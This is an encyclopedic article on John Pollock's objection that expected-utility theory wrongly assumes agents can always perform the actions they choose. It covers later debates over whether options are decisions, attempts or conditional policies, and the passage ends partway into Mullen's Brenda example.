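# Pollock's action-omnipotence objection to expected-utility theory

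## Expected value and the assumption that agents can do what they choose

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in philosophy and economics, of rational choice under uncertainty. It holds that an agent should choose an alternative whose possible results have the highest probability-weighted average value. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002), the American philosopher John Pollock (1940–2009) argued that this procedure gives wrong results for ordinary actions because it ignores the chance that the agent will be unable to perform them. He proposed replacing expected value with another measure.

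### The rule and its examples

Pollock opens with the case of a person who has a free evening and could see a movie or stay home and read a book. Going to a movie is an action, a type of thing one can do. An act is a single performance of an action, such as this evening's trip to a particular theater. People deliberate about actions rather than acts because an act does not exist until someone performs it.

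The theory starts from a set of alternative actions, the agent's options. It also needs a list of possible outcomes, drawn up so that exactly one of them will come about. Each outcome O has a utility U(O), a number for how good it is, and a probability PROB(O/A), which is how likely O is given that the agent performs action A. The expected value of A is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

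EV(A) = Σ U(O)·PROB(O/A)

The sum runs over all the outcomes. Pollock uses "optimality prescription" for the rule that an agent should choose an action that no alternative exceeds in expected value. Most writers call expected value "expected utility", but Pollock keeps that term for his own measure.

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), a classic text, Richard Jeffrey illustrated the rule with a dinner guest who can bring only one bottle of wine and does not know whether the hosts will serve chicken or beef. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, assigns numbers to the example. The guest thinks there is a 60% chance of chicken, believes white goes with chicken and red with beef, and values the right wine at 10 and the wrong wine at 0. Bringing red then has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and bringing white has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the guest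 should bring white.

The classic derivations of the rule start from different premises. Leonard Savage started from axioms about rational choice, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from preferences among consequences that include lotteries, and Jeffrey from preferences among states of affairs, where actions are the states of affairs an agent can make true. Pollock objects to the conclusion they share, so he need not choose among the derivations.

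Pollock needs the rule to be about ordinary actions, and the texts support that reading. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) imagines a man finishing an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the five eggs but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing the egg away guarantees a five-egg omelet but may waste a good egg. According to Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, this is the book's only example. For each act, the outcome depends only on whether the egg is good or rotten, and Savage's table doesn't include the possibility that the man drops it.

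Jeffrey's other examples include choosing between buying a weekend ticket to the beach and paying by the day, and between arming with nuclear weapons and disarming. A government can decide to arm but fail to do so.

Savage's formal definition is more abstract than his example. He defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Pollock replies that this definition doesn't restrict what kinds of action count, because one can associate such a function with an ordinary action as easily as with any other. Mullen also finds that Savage and Jeffrey say little about what makes something an option.

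### The bus strike

Suppose pleasure is all that matters and the person choosing between the movie and the book would enjoy the movie more. The only way to get to the theater is by bus, and the person thinks there is a 50% chance that the buses are on strike. Pollock says this surely bears on whether to choose the movie, yet it does not change the expected value of going to the movie.

The reason is that PROB(O/A) is conditional on the person going. Expected value therefore averages only over cases in which the person goes. The buses must be running in those cases, so the average leaves out every case in which the strike keeps the person at home.

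Pollock gives no utilities for this example. For illustration, let the movie be worth 10, an evening's reading 6, and a wasted trip to the bus stop 0.

| | No strike (50%) | Strike (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the movie | 10 | cannot happen | 10 |
| Try to go to the movie | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay home and read | 6 | 6 | 6 |

By the optimality prescription, the person should go to the movie, since going has an expected value of 10 and reading has an expected value of 6. But the person can only try to go, and trying has an expected value of 5. If the chance of a strike rises to 99%, the expected value of trying falls to 0.1, while that of going is still 10. Reading has a higher expected value than trying to go whenever a strike is more than 40% likely.

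The size of the mistake depends on how much the person loses if the attempt fails. If the person could walk back from the bus stop and still get the full 6 from the book, trying would average 8, and the rule would have picked the better course, though by luck. Ability matters most when a failed attempt causes a large loss or rules out the alternative.

Pollock calls the missing assumption "action omnipotence": the agent can infallibly perform every action under consideration. Where it holds, choosing an action and performing it come to the same thing, and an average over the cases of performance leaves nothing out. His objection is that the rule is reasonable only under this assumption, and that the assumption is false of the actions people actually deliberate about. Set out in steps, it runs:

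1. The expected value of an action is an average over what happens if the agent performs it.
2. Agents are often unsure whether they will be able to perform an ordinary action.
3. That uncertainty bears on which action they should choose.
4. So a rule that ranks ordinary actions by expected value alone will sometimes pick the wrong one.

The claim about expected value is true by definition, and nobody will dispute that agents' ability to do what they choose is uncertain. The claim that this uncertainty matters to the choice rests on intuition about cases. Pollock acknowledges this, since he thinks any defense of the optimality prescription must ultimately rest on cases too, on whether it yields the right choices in concrete examples. The intuition is strong. If someone has a good book at home but sets out for the theater almost certain that no bus will come, they have chosen badly, even if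 the movie would have been excellent.

Savage handles ignorance of this kind by dividing the states further. If the man with the eggs does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage uses four states, according to whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Adding a state in which the buses are on strike requires changing the option as well, because an act in Savage's sense must have a consequence in every state. Going to the movie has none in the state where nobody can get there, but walking to the bus stop and waiting does. Pollock notes that practical decision analysts make this change. They move the uncertainty from the action to its consequences by comparing trying to go with staying home. He denies that this solves the problem in general, because an agent may be unable even to try.

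### Why causal decision theory is also a target

Philosophers had already revised the definition of expected value for a different reason. An action can be evidence for an outcome, and so make it more probable, without causing it. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, illustrates this with a case he credits to Robert Stalnaker. In this case, smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a certain gene both makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer. PROB(cancer/smoking) is high because smoking is a sign of the gene, so the standard formula lowers the expected value of smoking. That seems wrong, since abstaining doesn't change whether someone has the gene.

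Causal decision theory is the family of theories that weigh outcomes by what an action would bring about, not by what it is evidence for. Allan Gibbard, William Harper, Howard Sobel, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis developed versions of it in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Pollock's own version replaces PROB(O/A) with a causal probability:

C-PROB<sub>A</sub>(O) = Σ PROB(B)·PROB(O/A&B)

Here B ranges over the background conditions already in place when the agent acts, such as having the gene or lacking it. Each condition keeps the probability it had before the choice, so choosing to smoke no longer raises the probability of having the gene. Smoking then has the higher expected value because the agent enjoys it.

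The causal theory changes which probability goes into the average, but the formula still gives the chance of each outcome on the supposition that the agent performs the action. So although Pollock considers the causal theory the better variant, he raises the same objection to it. Suppose someone offers you ten dollars to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or a hundred to wiggle your right one, which is paralyzed and may or may not have recovered by then. The causal expected value of wiggling the right finger is a hundred dollars, however unlikely the finger is to recover. In the 2002 paper, Pollock calls his problem "orthogonal" to the one that led to causal theories, meaning that it arises whichever kind of probability one uses.

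Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, reaches a similar diagnosis by a different argument. He imagines someone who finds a shrub and cannot tell whether its fruit are blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. If "eat a blueberry" counts as an option, both the evidential and the causal formula leave the risk of poisoning out of its expected value, because both suppose that the thing eaten is a blueberry. A similar problem arises with raising one's arms. Raising them rules out being paralyzed, so a person who dreads paralysis would seem to have a reason to raise them, which is absurd. In each case the description of the option includes a fact the agent is unsure of, and both formulas treat that fact as settled.

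A causal theorist might reply that the strike is a background condition, so the causal formula holds its probability at 50%, where the standard formula lets it fall to zero. But the causal formula must then multiply that 50% by the probability of a pleasant evening given that the person goes to the movie and there is a strike. If the bus is the only way to get there, the person cannot go during a strike, and this probability has no obvious value. Pollock's definition avoids the gap by admitting only backgrounds consistent with the action, which he takes to cover every possibility. They do so only if the action is possible against every background, so the formula works where nothing can prevent the action, but not where something like a bus strike can.

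Causal theorists also do not usually treat the list of options as part of their subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the theory as starting from a given set of options. Lewis did define options, however. Schwarz's *What are our options?* quotes his definition of them as the most specific propositions that the agent can make hold "at will". On this definition, only what the agent is able to do counts as an option. But that is little help to the person at home with the book, who can go to the movie at will if the buses are running but not otherwise, and does not know whether they are.

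### Decision theory as pure mathematics

Some decision theorists reject the objection at the outset. Pollock was surprised to learn in conversation that they regard expected-utility theory as abstract mathematics, defined completely by its axioms. On this reading, the theory ranks the members of some set by expected value but doesn't specify what the members are. A second theory has to interpret it by identifying the "decision-theoretic actions". If the two together give bad advice, the second is at fault.

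In his later chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey similarly sets aside every substantive question about which beliefs and desires are reasonable and describes what remains of decision theory as "bare logic", a framework for keeping track of judgments and testing arguments for validity. He also makes a passing concession to Pollock's point. When discussing plans to do one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not, he puts the probability that the agent does the planned thing near 1 but not at 1, partly because one may "bungle an attempt". Yet he still values an option by its expected utility given that the agent makes it true, which leaves out bungled attempts.

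Pollock does not object to the abstract reading itself, but he argues that decision theory, so understood, is not a theory of rational choice, because a theory of rational choice explains how an agent should decide what to do. The mathematics alone gives the dinner guest no reason to bring white wine. To supply one, we have to add that bringing white wine is among the options to be ranked. But that is an ordinary action, which a bus strike could prevent, so the objection applies again.

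This seems right, and later writers on options agree. Schwarz allows that we can perhaps ignore what the options are if decision theory is only the abstract study of decision problems, but not if we use it to explain the choices people make, prescribe the choices they ought to make, or define what it is to have beliefs and desires. Mullen argues that a norm is missing. Savage and Jeffrey constrain an agent's preferences over arbitrary functions or propositions, many of which nobody could choose. To derive advice from these constraints, we must add that an agent ought to choose an option to which she prefers no other, and that norm is empty without an account of options.

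The abstract reading protects the theorems, because an obstacle such as a bus strike cannot refute an axiom about preference. But it cannot justify citing those theorems as grounds for choosing one ordinary action over another. Pollock sees two ways to restore the connection between the theorems and ordinary choices. One is to apply the optimality prescription only to actions that cannot fail, and then explain how choices among those settle an ordinary choice, such as the one between a movie and a book. The other is to keep ordinary actions as the options and change the measure that ranks them.

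## Can options be limited to acts that cannot fail?

If nothing could stop an agent from performing any of her options, a case like the bus strike could not arise and the optimality prescription would be safe. Pollock therefore looks for actions of this kind, and he sets a strict test. An action A is infallibly performable if and only if

PROB(A/try-A) = 1 and PROB(can-try-A) = 1

To count as an act that cannot fail, it must be certain that the agent can try it and that she will succeed if she tries. Lifting a heavy box does not qualify if she might be too weak to lift it or might be asleep when the time comes. Pollock stays neutral about the kind of probability involved, so anyone who thinks of probabilities as degrees of confidence can read them that way.

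Brian Skyrms accepts a principle called strict coherence, on which only necessary truths have probability 1. It is never a necessary truth that someone can do something, so on this view people can never be certain that they can perform an action. Pollock notes this point but does not rely on it. He argues that people cannot be certain that they can perform any bodily movement, decision or attempt, even if they can be certain of some things that might have been false.

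### Bodily movements

A defender of the prescription could say that going to a movie is too complicated to be an option, since it takes a series of simpler actions. The same reasoning would rule out making a cup of coffee, but a theory of rational choice should cover choices such as whether to make coffee or work in the garden. Pollock puts actions on a continuum from wiggling a finger to saving the world, and people clearly deliberate about many in the middle.

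Pollock rejects a suggestion he had heard, that action omnipotence holds for basic acts. If it did, choices about coffee could perhaps be built up from choices about these simpler acts. Philosophers of action call an act basic if the agent does not perform it by performing another act. Someone turns on a light by throwing a switch, and throws the switch by moving a finger, but normally she just moves the finger. Pollock replies that only particular acts are basic, not types of action. A person with a paralyzed finger can wiggle it with the other hand, and then wiggling it is not basic. Wiggling a finger is at most "potentially basic", meaning that people can sometimes do it directly. This does not guarantee that they always can wiggle it, since someone whose finger is paralyzed and whose other hand is tied cannot.

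If the paralyzed right finger has a 5% chance of recovering in time, someone who chooses the offer of $100 for wiggling it can expect only $5 on average. The prescription still favors that choice over the offer of $10 for wiggling the left finger.

*Options Must Be External* (Koon 2020) defends treating bodily movements as options. For Koon, an option specifies what an agent does, over a short interval, with every muscle and mental faculty under her conscious control. Only combinations she can perform count as options. Koon argues that people often know which simple movements they can make at least as well as they know which decisions they can make.

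That may be true, but it does not meet Pollock's test, because an agent can have an ability without being certain of it. Koon acknowledges this difficulty and credits Pollock with grappling with it. Suppose someone believes, correctly but without certainty, that she can cross a canyon on a tightrope. It seems reasonable for her to stay off the rope even if getting across would be the best result. Koon would also require that the agent's evidence support the belief that she can perform the option. But the woman may have that evidence and still have good reason not to try to cross.

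### Decisions

Someone with a paralyzed muscle can still decide to move it, so decisions seem less likely to fail than movements. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed to Pollock in conversation that options be limited to decisions, and Pollock had suggested something similar in 1995. On this view, called options-as-decisions, the person with a free evening compares deciding to go to the movie with deciding to stay home. Being stopped by a bus strike is then one possible outcome of deciding to go.

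Pollock is unsure that people can always decide. He reports a question from Terry Connolly about whether an addicted smoker can literally decide to stop, rather than just pay lip service to the idea. But his main complaint is that deciding to do something has consequences that are irrelevant to whether one should do it. If he decided to run for Congress, his wife might be angry and he might feel guilty, but if he actually ran, she might get excited and he might see that it was the right thing to do. He also imagines deciding to go to the grocery store, then being distracted all afternoon and never going, even though he hasn't changed his mind. The chance of this lowers the expected value of deciding to go, but Pollock thinks it has no bearing on whether he should go.

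Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, starts from almost the same problem and favors treating decisions as the options. Jane, a hiker, comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and that would be best because she would avoid a detour. But the water is mid-thigh deep, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden denies that she ought to ford the creek. Like Pollock, he points out that the expected value of fording takes no account of what would happen if she tried and failed.

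What, then, are Jane's options? Hedden is concerned with what a person ought to do in light of her own beliefs. If your friend has a headache and you have good reason to think the pills in your hand are painkillers, you ought in this sense to hand them over, even if they are really rat poison. Hedden wants this "ought" to guide agents, to support fair criticism of them, and to predict what rational people will do. He argues that it can do so only if options meet three constraints:

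- The agent is able to do whatever is an option for her.
- She believes that she is able to do it.
- Any agent with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

Hedden argues that people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He imagines a twin of Jane's who shares all her beliefs and desires but cannot ford her own creek. If options depended on actual strength, Jane ought to cross and her twin ought to go home, yet neither could tell whether she was the one able to cross. It would also be strange to criticize only one of them for turning back.

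Hedden concludes that an agent's options are all and only the decisions she can make at that moment. Jane can decide to ford the creek or decide to turn back, and the chance of being swept away counts against deciding to ford it. To show that decisions meet his constraints, Hedden uses Michael Bratman's view that a person can decide to do something as long as she does not believe the decision would be ineffective. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this view. Someone offers you a large sum if you decide now to drink a toxin that will make you briefly ill. You get the money for deciding, whether or not you later drink. It seems you cannot win the money, because you know you would change your mind once the drink was in front of you. On Bratman's view, the smoker who is convinced she will relapse cannot decide to quit either. But her own belief is what prevents her from deciding, so she is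 in a position to know that she cannot make this decision.

Hedden's examples also weaken Pollock's complaint about irrelevant consequences. Suppose you would rather skip church tomorrow, but you believe that God punishes people who decide to stay home and spares those who oversleep. The expected value of staying home may be high because it averages over both ways of staying home. But you cannot choose to oversleep by accident, and Hedden reasonably holds that the punishment should count in full. Similarly, if Pollock cannot run for Congress without first deciding to, an assessment of that decision includes both his wife's anger and her later excitement.

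The grocery trip is harder to judge, because Pollock is asking whether going is a good idea, while Hedden is asking what to decide. Hedden's example of poor follow-through is a professor invited to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, and worst to accept and never write it, which is what the professor expects to happen after accepting. Hedden says the professor ought to decide to decline. By the same reasoning, a shopper who knows she often doesn't follow through on her afternoon plans has a reason to order a delivery. Pollock is right that her poor follow-through does not make a trip to the store any less worthwhile if she takes it, but it does seem relevant to what she should decide.

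Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, adopt options-as-decisions for their work on causal decision theory and cite both Hedden and Pollock in support. They hold that something is an option only if the agent is sure that deciding on it guarantees choosing it, and they "therefore identify options and decisions". Pollock supports their premise, since he argues that the prescription is reasonable only for actions that cannot fail. But he considers identifying options with decisions and rejects it.

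### Whether anyone can be sure of deciding

The remaining question is whether outside forces can stop a person from making a decision. Harry Frankfurt described cases in which a hidden intervener will step in if someone is about to choose something the intervener doesn't want. If such a demon would strike you down before you could decide to cross a creek, you cannot decide to cross it, whatever you believe, so your options depend on more than your beliefs and desires. Hedden replies that a person in the demon's power lacks the capacities that make her subject to rational requirements, and that there is therefore nothing she ought to do.

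Koon tests Hedden's reply with a man who can decide to invest his savings, buy lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will redirect his thoughts if he is about to choose the woodchipper. The man has no wish to jump, and he buys the tickets. Surely he ought to have invested, but on Hedden's reply the angel's presence excuses him. Hedden later narrowed the reply to cases where the intervener would block the choice that looks best. So Koon replaces the angel with an imp who would block the decision to invest. If the man then chose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets, he would still be making a terrible choice.

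Koon's main argument starts from the possibility that, for any agent at any moment, someone in exactly the same mental state is about to be killed by an unseen bus. Carrying out any option takes time, even if the option is only a decision, and this duplicate has no time left. She cannot do anything, so by Hedden's ability constraint she has no options. If people in the same mental state must have the same options, the original agent has none either, and the same holds for everyone at every time. Koon gives up the requirement that people in the same mental state have the same options and keeps the ability constraint. Without that constraint, we could be obliged to do the impossible, such as curing cancer last Tuesday.

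The argument relies on a strict sense of "able", in which a person is able to decide only if she will live long enough to finish deciding. In a looser sense, the duplicate is able to decide because she has the skill and nothing has interfered yet. Hedden could use the looser sense to save his constraints, but that sense would not help anyone looking for infallibly performable actions, because it counts people as able to make decisions they will never get to make.

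Schwarz raises more ordinary doubts, pointing out that a person may be unsure whether she has the willpower to make a decision, or what exactly she has decided. Hedden later dropped the belief constraint. According to Koon, Hedden found no way around the objection that decision theory cannot accommodate an agent's uncertainty about her own options. Mullen requires more than belief, typically limiting options to decisions the agent is certain she can make.

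### Attempts

Pollock once thought that people can always try, even when they cannot succeed, and that options should therefore be tryings. This works well in the finger example. Suppose you are certain to move the left finger if you try, and let p be the probability that you can move the right one if you try. Trying to move the left finger has an expected value of $10, and trying to move the right one has an expected value of $100 × p. You should try the right finger if p is greater than 0.1, so if p is only 0.05 you should try the left.

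Pollock gave up the idea because he came to think that people cannot always try. Suppose he shows you a wooden block, burns it up in an incinerator, and asks you to paint it red. Pollock says that nothing you could do would count as trying, because you believe the block is gone. If he had only fooled you into thinking he burned it, someone else could paint it, but you still could not try. If he had burned it but you thought it was in front of paint sprayers, you could try by throwing the switch.

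The example relies on Pollock's account of trying. He holds that, except for simple movements a person can make directly, trying to do something means trying to carry out a plan for doing it. So you may be unable to try to paint the block because you have no plan, have no paint, or do not know which block in the pile it is. You may expect to have all three when you decide, and find out later that you lack at least one.

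Pollock argues that there is always a gap between deciding and acting. Nobody can literally decide whether to do something at this very instant, since she is already either doing it or not. Whether the gap is years or a few seconds, she cannot be absolutely certain that she will be able to try when the moment comes. Even perfect knowledge of her present state of mind would not make her certain, because her ability to try depends on her later state of mind. Pollock concludes that trying is not infallibly performable, that nothing else seems to be either, and that a rule restricted to infallibly performable actions would have nothing to apply to.

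In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2024) reject the assumption behind the burned block, arguing that people can try to do what they believe to be impossible. Someone who is certain that a brick wall will not fall can still try to push it over, for exercise or to prove how strong it is. She is not just pretending, because a pretended push would prove nothing about the wall. Similarly, a teacher who knows that no one can trisect a 60-degree angle with straightedge and compass can still try to do it in front of a class.

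Some things seem impossible even to try, such as lifting a rock while staying still. Holguín and Lederman explain that people asked to do this have simply not thought of a way to try. When asked to lift the rock using only their minds, most will stare at it, scrunch up their faces and imagine it rising. Similarly, someone could presumably stare at the ashes of the block and will them to turn red. If that counts as trying, then trying is possible in the burned block case but certain to fail, and the expected value of trying already takes that failure into account.

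They also argue that trying cannot itself fail. If someone tries to try to do something, then she tries to do it. It is hard to describe an exception. For example, you could hardly say that you didn't try to lift a rock with your mind but did try to try. They think that trying to try is the same thing as trying. They offer this as support for treating tryings as the options in decision theory. They take from Pollock the idea that an option should be something a person is guaranteed to do if she tries, and trying meets that condition.

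This secures only half of Pollock's definition. Let the action A be trying to do B. If Holguín and Lederman are right, then

PROB(try-B / try-(try-B)) = 1

but also

PROB(can-try-(try-B)) = PROB(can-try-B)

The chance that the agent cannot try to do B is the same as before. Holguín and Lederman say that their thesis does not guarantee that people are able to try. For example, a chip in someone's brain might kill her as soon as she was about to try. And nobody can try to prove that a number is prime if it has more digits than there are atoms in the universe and nobody can grasp it.

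Their account therefore does not cover someone who has thought of no way to try. In explaining the rock example, they agree with Pollock that such a person cannot try until a way occurs to her, and someone deciding about tomorrow cannot be certain that one will. It also does not cover someone who will lose her chance before she acts. If she falls asleep or dies first, she neither tries nor tries to try, and the thesis is still true of her.

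A defender could limit options to attempts that begin at once. Pollock would answer that something could go wrong even in a split second, but his requirement that failure be impossible seems stricter than a usable theory needs. Ignoring a one-in-a-million chance that something stops the agent in the next half second changes an expected value of $100 by a hundredth of a cent. The prescription to maximize expected utility could therefore be very nearly right about such attempts.

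But most deliberation is about later acts, such as moving a finger in ten minutes or going to a movie this evening. Holguín and Lederman use "try" so broadly that buying a plane ticket to Nepal can count as trying to climb Everest, so a person could perhaps start trying to get to the movie now by looking up the bus times. But trying to go would then cover anything from glancing at a timetable to waiting an hour at the bus stop. These differ greatly in the time and effort they take and in their chance of success, and a defender of the theory would have to specify which of them is being compared with reading the book.

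### Proposals in print before 2002

The literature already contained some proposals about which actions are infallibly performable when Pollock wrote that he knew of no concrete ones. Schwarz lists earlier works that identify options with inner events of trying, intending or deciding: two papers by Howard Sobel (1971 and 1983), a 1983 paper by Paul Weirich, and James Joyce's 1999 book. Pollock himself mentions a passing remark of Jeffrey's that points toward trying.

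Sobel comes closest to what Pollock was looking for. Schwarz names him as the most prominent defender in print of the requirement that an agent assign probability 1 to being able to make an option true. Sobel also stipulated that a rational agent is certain she can do something only if she really can. That would rule out mistakes about one's abilities, but Schwarz questions the stipulation because a rational person's evidence can be misleading. Weirich pointed to a different advantage of decisions. People often decide now what to do much later, such as where to go on vacation, and the immediate result is an intention, not an outward act. Pollock's doubts about deciding and trying apply to these proposals as much as to the ones he had heard in conversation, so overlooking them does little to weaken his argument.

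Lewis (1981) defines options as the most detailed propositions an agent can make true at will, without mentioning inner events. Hedden takes this to include anything the agent is able to do, which would make fording the creek an option for Jane. Schwarz argues in *What are our options? (again)* that this is a misreading, because Lewis also requires the options to form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true. Suppose Bob suspects, correctly, that a button is a light switch. He can turn on the light by pressing it. But if turning on the light with the button is an option, then so is leaving this working light switch alone, and some further option would have to cover the possibility that the button is not a light switch. Bob cannot make it true that the button is not a light switch, so turning on the light is not an option.

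The same reasoning rules out fording the creek, as Pollock and Hedden both want. But it also rules out simply pressing the button, because Bob can make true the more detailed proposition that he presses a button that is a light switch, and Lewis admits only the most detailed propositions. In this case, as in many others, the definition leaves the agent with no options.

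## Counting the chance that an agent cannot even try

Pollock finds no actions that are certain to succeed, so he keeps ordinary actions as the options and changes the measure used to rank them. He develops the new measure by starting with simpler ones and correcting each where it ranks actions badly.

### Building the measure

An obvious idea is to multiply the expected value of an action by the chance of succeeding if one tries:

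EV(A)·PROB(A/try-A)

Pollock rejects this because failed attempts can leave the agent worse off. Someone who tries to move a boulder by leaning on a pry bar uses energy, and may pull a back muscle, even if the boulder stays where it is. Suppose moving the boulder is worth 10, the effort has a value of −4, and the chance of success is 25%. The person loses 4 every time and gains 10 only one time in four, which is an average loss of 1.5. The formula instead takes the expected value of moving the boulder, which is 6, and multiplies it by 25% to get a gain of 1.5. This discounts the effort along with the reward, even though the person makes the effort whether or not the boulder moves.

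The expected value of trying, EV(try-A), avoids this mistake. It averages over successful and failed attempts, including the effort and any side effects of each. But it leaves out the chance that the agent will be unable to try. Pollock imagines a war game in which a player plans to attack with an airplane that the opponent may destroy first. If the plane is destroyed, the player cannot try to attack with it. EV(try-A) covers only the cases in which the plane survives, so it stays the same however likely the plane is to be destroyed, which is a problem similar to the one in the bus strike example.

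It seems natural, then, to discount for this chance too:

EV(try-A)·PROB(can-try-A)

Pollock uses a money example to show that this is still wrong. You will get $10 whatever you do. Action A would bring you another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you can try it. Action B would bring you another $1, and you are certain that you can try it. Either action is sure to succeed if you try it. You should clearly choose A, since an even chance of an extra $10 is better than a certain extra $1. But the discount cuts the expected value of trying A from $20 to $10 and leaves B's at $11, so it ranks B above A.

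The mistake is to discount the $10 that you get in any case. Adding or subtracting the same amount from every outcome never changes which option has the highest ordinary expected value. But here, leaving out the guaranteed $10 gives A a score of $5 and B a score of $1, which reverses the ranking.

Pollock therefore discounts only what an action adds. His baseline is the null action, or nil, which consists in performing none of the alternatives. Nil need not be one of the options, since its only job is to supply a number to subtract. That suggests this measure:

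PROB(can-try-A)·[EV(try-A) – EV(nil)]

Another example shows why the baseline needs adjusting. You have no money, but you have a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery for a single $20 bill. Holding a $20 bill in your hand and rotating it through a full circle would make you no better or worse off. But you can try this only if you have won, so trying it has an expected value of $20, while nil has an expected value of a small fraction of a cent. Subtracting the second value from the first gives the pointless rotation a value of almost $20.

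In Pollock's version, multiplying by one in a million makes the error tiny, but it can be large. Suppose your chance of winning is 50%, and treat doing nothing as no evidence about whether you won. The rotation then scores 0.5 × (20 – 10) = $5, which beats an action certain to earn you $4. The remedy is to compare trying with doing nothing in the same circumstances, namely those in which you can try. Someone who holds the bill and doesn't rotate it also has $20, so the rotation adds nothing. Pollock's expected utility is accordingly

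PROB(can-try-A)·[EV(try-A) – EV(nil/can-try-A)]

The last term is the expected value of doing nothing, given that the agent can try A. If there is no chance that she can try, Pollock sets the score at zero.

In the money example, A scores 0.5 × (20 – 10) = 5, and B scores 1 × (11 – 10) = 1. When the agent is sure to be able to try, as with the trip to the bus stop, the measure ranks actions by the expected value of trying them. When she is also sure to succeed, it gives the same ranking as the optimality prescription, which is therefore a special case of the new rule.

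### Trying if you can

Pollock admits that the formula looks ad hoc, because he adjusted it until it gave the right answers. He defends it by proving that it ranks actions in the same order as the expected values of certain conditional policies.

A conditional policy is a policy of doing A if some condition P holds, and none of the alternatives otherwise. A driver might decide, for example, which way to go if there is construction on the usual route. The condition has to concern something already settled when the time for A comes. Pollock defines the probability of an outcome under such a policy as

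PROB<sub>A if P</sub>(O) = PROB(P)·PROB(O/P&A) + PROB(~P)·PROB(O/~P&nil)

where ~P means that P is false. Multiplying by the utility of each outcome and adding up gives his first theorem:

EV(A if P) = PROB(P)·EV(A/P) + PROB(~P)·EV(nil/~P)

Here EV(A/P) is the expected value of A given that P is true. The policy that matters is "try A if you can try A". The rest of the proof compares it with doing nothing:

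1. Nobody tries A without being able to, so EV(try-A/can-try-A) is the same as EV(try-A). The policy therefore has an expected value of PROB(can-try-A)·EV(try-A) + PROB(cannot-try-A)·EV(nil/cannot-try-A).
2. Now replace trying with doing nothing. The policy "do nothing if you can try A, and nothing otherwise" has an expected value of PROB(can-try-A)·EV(nil/can-try-A) + PROB(cannot-try-A)·EV(nil/cannot-try-A).
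3. Subtract the second value from the first. The terms for being unable to try are identical, so they cancel. What remains is PROB(can-try-A)·[EV(try-A) – EV(nil/can-try-A)], which is Pollock's expected utility of A.
4. Doing nothing in either case is simply doing nothing. So the amount subtracted is always EV(nil), whichever action is under consideration, and subtracting the same amount from every policy leaves their order unchanged.

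The money example shows the result in numbers. Someone who adopts the policy for A has an even chance of $20 or $10.

| | Chance of being able to try | Expected value of trying | Pollock's expected utility | Expected value of "try if you can" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $20 | 5 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = $15 |
| B | 100% | $11 | 1 | $11 |

Both measures put A ahead by 4. The policies are each worth $10 more than the scores because they include the guaranteed $10.

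Pollock thinks the examples led to the formula because people can't be sure of performing an action, or even of being able to try, so choosing an action amounts to deciding to try it if they can. Applying his new measure to actions is equivalent to applying the old measure, expected utility, to policies of the form "try the action if you can". Someone who regards decision theory as abstract mathematics can therefore keep the optimality prescription and interpret its "actions" as these policies.

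An agent who finds out in time that A is impossible could also follow the policy "A if you can, otherwise B", which is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 11 = $15.50. Pollock mentions more general policies like this but does not need them for the equivalence. Leaving them out is reasonable when judging how good A is, but it can undervalue a choice that leaves a fallback open.

Pollock also leaves open whether the axioms of preference behind decision theory remain reasonable when the options are conditional policies. The policies meet Savage's requirement of a consequence in every state of the world, since the agent does nothing where trying is impossible. But Savage's axioms also concern preferences among a vast range of other acts, and showing that they suit conditional policies would need a separate argument. Pollock notes that the policies also differ from the "mixed acts" Savage discusses, which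 require the probability of the outcome to be independent of the condition. Until someone examines the axioms, the case for the new measure rests on the examples and on the idea that choosing an action means deciding to try it if possible.

For causal decision theory, Pollock (2003) replaces EV(try-A) with EV(try-A/can-try-A). The two are equal in the standard theory because trying implies being able to try, but they can differ in the causal theory because background conditions keep the probabilities they had before the action. Suppose the plane in the war game stands on an undefended airstrip. If it is still there when the player wants to use it, earlier attacks are more likely to have crippled the enemy's air force, and the new attack is more likely to succeed. The causal expected value of trying does not reflect this evidence unless one explicitly adds the condition that the player can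 try. With this change, the equivalence with conditional policies still holds.

Pollock kept the measure in his later book *Thinking about Acting* (2006). In a review of the book, the philosopher Adam Morton calls "try" a subtle and ambiguous word, but reports Pollock's argument that at least some of its ambiguities do not affect the differences in value between actions. Morton worries more that an agent who allows for her uncertainty about what she can do has more to calculate than the idealized agent of the standard theory. He writes that "being knowingly finite seems harder yet" than being finite. The extra calculation is slight in the money example, but it grows when the agent has to estimate what would happen if she were able to act but did nothing.

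### Brenda, Jane and the wrong dangers

Mullen argues that Pollock's conditional policies take account of dangers that have nothing to do with the action under consideration. In his example, a hiker named Brenda comes to a raging creek. She would slightly rather cross and continue her hike than go home and watch television. She is certain she can go home, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that she cannot even decide to cross, because a supernatural being called Black may strike her down just as she is about to decide. In fact she can do either. Mullen assigns a value of 10 to continuing the hike, 0 to going home, and –50 to being struck down.

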